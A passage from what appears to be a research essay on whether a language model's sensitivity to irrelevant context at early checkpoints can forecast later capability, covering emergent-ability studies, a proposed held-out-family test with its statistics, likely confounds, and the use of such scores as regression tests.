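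Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, explain sudden gains by separating easy questions from hard ones. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. As training computation increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. At first these trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall score flat. The overall score rose sharply when scores on the easy questions began to rise for the second time.

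One of the hard questions asks what heat doesn't flow from. Smaller models assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They seem to have answered as if the word "doesn't" were missing, much like the models that called a beagle a dog when asked what it was not.

To forecast the take-off, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below that point, and averaged the two. The averaged curve predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. However, they had located the take-off by looking at the full results and chosen curves to suit the shapes they had seen, so this was not a true forecast. Some of the recovery on hard questions may also be regression to the mean, since they selected those questions for the smaller models' low scores.

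On-topic distractors could be informative in this situation because, like the overlooked "doesn't", they can lead a model to solve an easier problem than the intended one. If the harm they caused peaked and began to fall while overall accuracy was still flat, that could be an early sign that accuracy would rise. Pseudo-words probably wouldn't provide this sign because they offer no easier problem. Sorting questions by difficulty might reveal the same turning point from ordinary scores, so distractors would be worth using only if they revealed it sooner.

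Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that an apparent jump in capability can come from chance differences between training runs. They trained small models to count and to add, with 250 random seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle sequences longer than any in training and one that mostly couldn't.

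For addition, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden gain or a smooth one. For counting, making the models wider lowered the chance of success over part of the range, but the successful runs kept getting better.

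Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then retrained the model 20 times on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs failed to learn the answer format, and the others scored at or above chance on MMLU. With the same mixture, all 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored above chance.

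Reliance could add more information here than in the other two cases. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same size, data and amount of training, so a forecaster can't use these to predict which runs will succeed. How a run responds to irrelevant text at an early checkpoint might distinguish them, but so might small differences in loss. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure reliance, but other researchers could repeat the smaller experiments and measure it.

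### A test on held-out families

A fair test would compare forecasts made with and without reliance, on models from families that played no part in fitting them:

1. Collect many training runs from different families, with several seeds at each size if possible.
2. At an early checkpoint, perhaps a fifth of the way through training, measure the irrelevant-context share and INS separately for each kind of irrelevant text.
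3. At the same checkpoint, record the predictors that forecasters already have, including accuracy, loss, model size and training computation.
4. At the end of training, measure performance on harder tasks chosen in advance.
5. Leave out one family, fit both forecasts to the others, and predict the missing family's results. Repeat this for every family.

If *Y* is the later score and *X* stands for the existing predictors, the two forecasts are

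without reliance: *Y* = *a* + *bX*

with reliance: *Y* = *a* + *bX* + *c* × share + *d* × INS

and the gain from measuring reliance is

gain = 1 − (squared error with reliance)/(squared error without it)

This gain can't be negative on the data used for fitting, where even a column of random numbers will usually improve the fit a little. A positive gain is better evidence that reliance scores improve forecasts if it appears on a held-out family, where the scores could also make predictions worse. Researchers could also shuffle the reliance scores among the runs and repeat the analysis many times. The real scores should produce a larger gain than nearly all the shuffled ones.

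Holding out individual checkpoints or models wouldn't be enough, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are nearly identical and models in the same family share most of their training data and design.

The number of models is a serious limitation. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *n* models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With seven models, ρ must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so Σ*d*² can be no more than 12. Suppose the rankings by early reliance and later capability agree except that the model ranked first on reliance comes fourth on capability, moving three others up one place. Then Σ*d*² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the result only just passes. One more pair of neighbouring models in the wrong order could make it fail.

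A test might realistically include only seven models, the number of Cerebras-GPT models that Kukreja and colleagues tested. Even a perfect correlation between reliance and performance in that family would be weak evidence that reliance improves forecasts. The boost to random words grew with model size, and larger models generally perform better, so ranking the models by reliance or by performance would give largely the same order whether or not reliance predicted anything beyond what model size does.

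Any correlation between reliance on irrelevant context and capability will probably be modest once the forecast includes the existing predictors. Researchers need about 85 independent runs, plus one for each predictor they control for, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of that size would reduce the typical error of a forecast by only about 5%.

The collection of existing open models that Schaeffer and colleagues used contains about 20 models with many checkpoints, but only five families that could be held out for testing. Researchers could first train a few hundred small models with different seeds, which would provide enough runs to find out whether reliance predicts anything. They could then use the open families to test whether the relationship depends on one way of training.

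### What could produce a false signal

Reliance could give a false signal, most likely because it and later capability both depend on present capability. INS also tends to be high when a model is unsure of many answers, which creates a subtler version of this problem. If two checkpoints have the same accuracy, the less certain one may have a higher INS and also improve faster, because it is closer to learning the questions it misses.

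INS could then predict later accuracy even if the response to irrelevant text had no special importance. The study should therefore add the model's average uncertainty without irrelevant text, *s*(1 − *s*), to the existing predictors. If INS no longer improves the forecast with that predictor included, there is no reason to measure it for forecasting.

Early checkpoints also tend to score near chance, where irrelevant text may only change which letter the model chooses most often. Researchers can largely remove this effect by asking each four-option question four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. A model that always chooses A will then score 25% on the question, and its score won't change if irrelevant text makes it always choose B instead.

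Changes in training are harder to control for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of model designs and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Developers therefore have strong reasons to keep changing their data. OLMo-3's midtraining suggests that changing the data can alter stability even when accuracy stays about the same, so a formula fitted to last year's models might give the wrong forecast for this year's.

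The growth of reinforcement learning has already disrupted some trends but not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's trend accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, perhaps because the companies scaled up reinforcement learning at different times.

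If reinforcement learning also changes how models respond to irrelevant text, a reliance score could partly indicate which companies had adopted it. That would improve forecasts, but only until training changed again. Recording the amount of reinforcement learning directly would be better, but companies rarely publish it.

### Training on the distractors

Reliance would also lose its value as a signal if developers trained directly on the kind of text used to measure it. Yang and colleagues' experiments with GSM-DC show how easily this can happen. Training with many distractors greatly reduced a model's errors on distracting problems but hardly changed its accuracy on clean ones. Suppose a forecast adds two points of later accuracy for every one-point fall in INS. A developer who trains INS down from 6% to 2% will raise the forecast by eight points, even if the model is no better at anything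 else.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Users want models that ignore irrelevant text, so developers have good reason to include distractors in training. Published test questions can also enter the training data by accident. The incentive to train on distractors grows if regulators or companies base decisions on the score. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar concern that limits on pretraining loss could push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

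A low score on unfamiliar kinds of irrelevant text is better evidence than a low score on familiar ones. If a model has become much less sensitive to pseudo-words but responds as strongly as before to stray conversations and on-topic remarks, its developer has probably trained it on something like pseudo-words. An evaluator could keep some kinds of text private and write new examples for each round of testing.

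Testing the base model before post-training would avoid some of the problem, but developers can put distractors into pretraining and midtraining data too. Outsiders can't rule this out unless they know what the data contained. A forecast based on reliance should therefore be most trustworthy when the developer makes it for internal use and knows whether its training data has changed.

### Checking each new model for regressions

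A developer can also use reliance as a regression test to check whether a new version of a model has become worse at something the old one did well. The developer gives both versions the same questions with the same irrelevant text and compares the results. The test requires no assumption about how reliance relates to future capability. For example, it would have caught the loss of stability during OLMo-3's supervised fine-tuning, when accuracy changed only modestly.

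The test needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from noise. Suppose that irrelevant text causes errors on 10% of questions in the old version of a model and 15% in the new one. With 100 questions, the five-point difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 500 questions, it is about 2.4 times the standard error, which is fairly convincing evidence of a real change.

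The developer should score meaningless strings, on-topic distractors and instruction-like text separately, but running more tests produces more false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a developer would see at least one false alarm in about 23% of comparisons where nothing had changed. Using a 1% level for each test would reduce this to about 5%.

Each comparison should include some newly written text in case the old examples have entered the training data. The developer should also run the old version of the model on the new text, because otherwise harder distractors could make the new version seem worse. If the new version does better on the old examples but no better on the new ones, it has probably learned the old examples.
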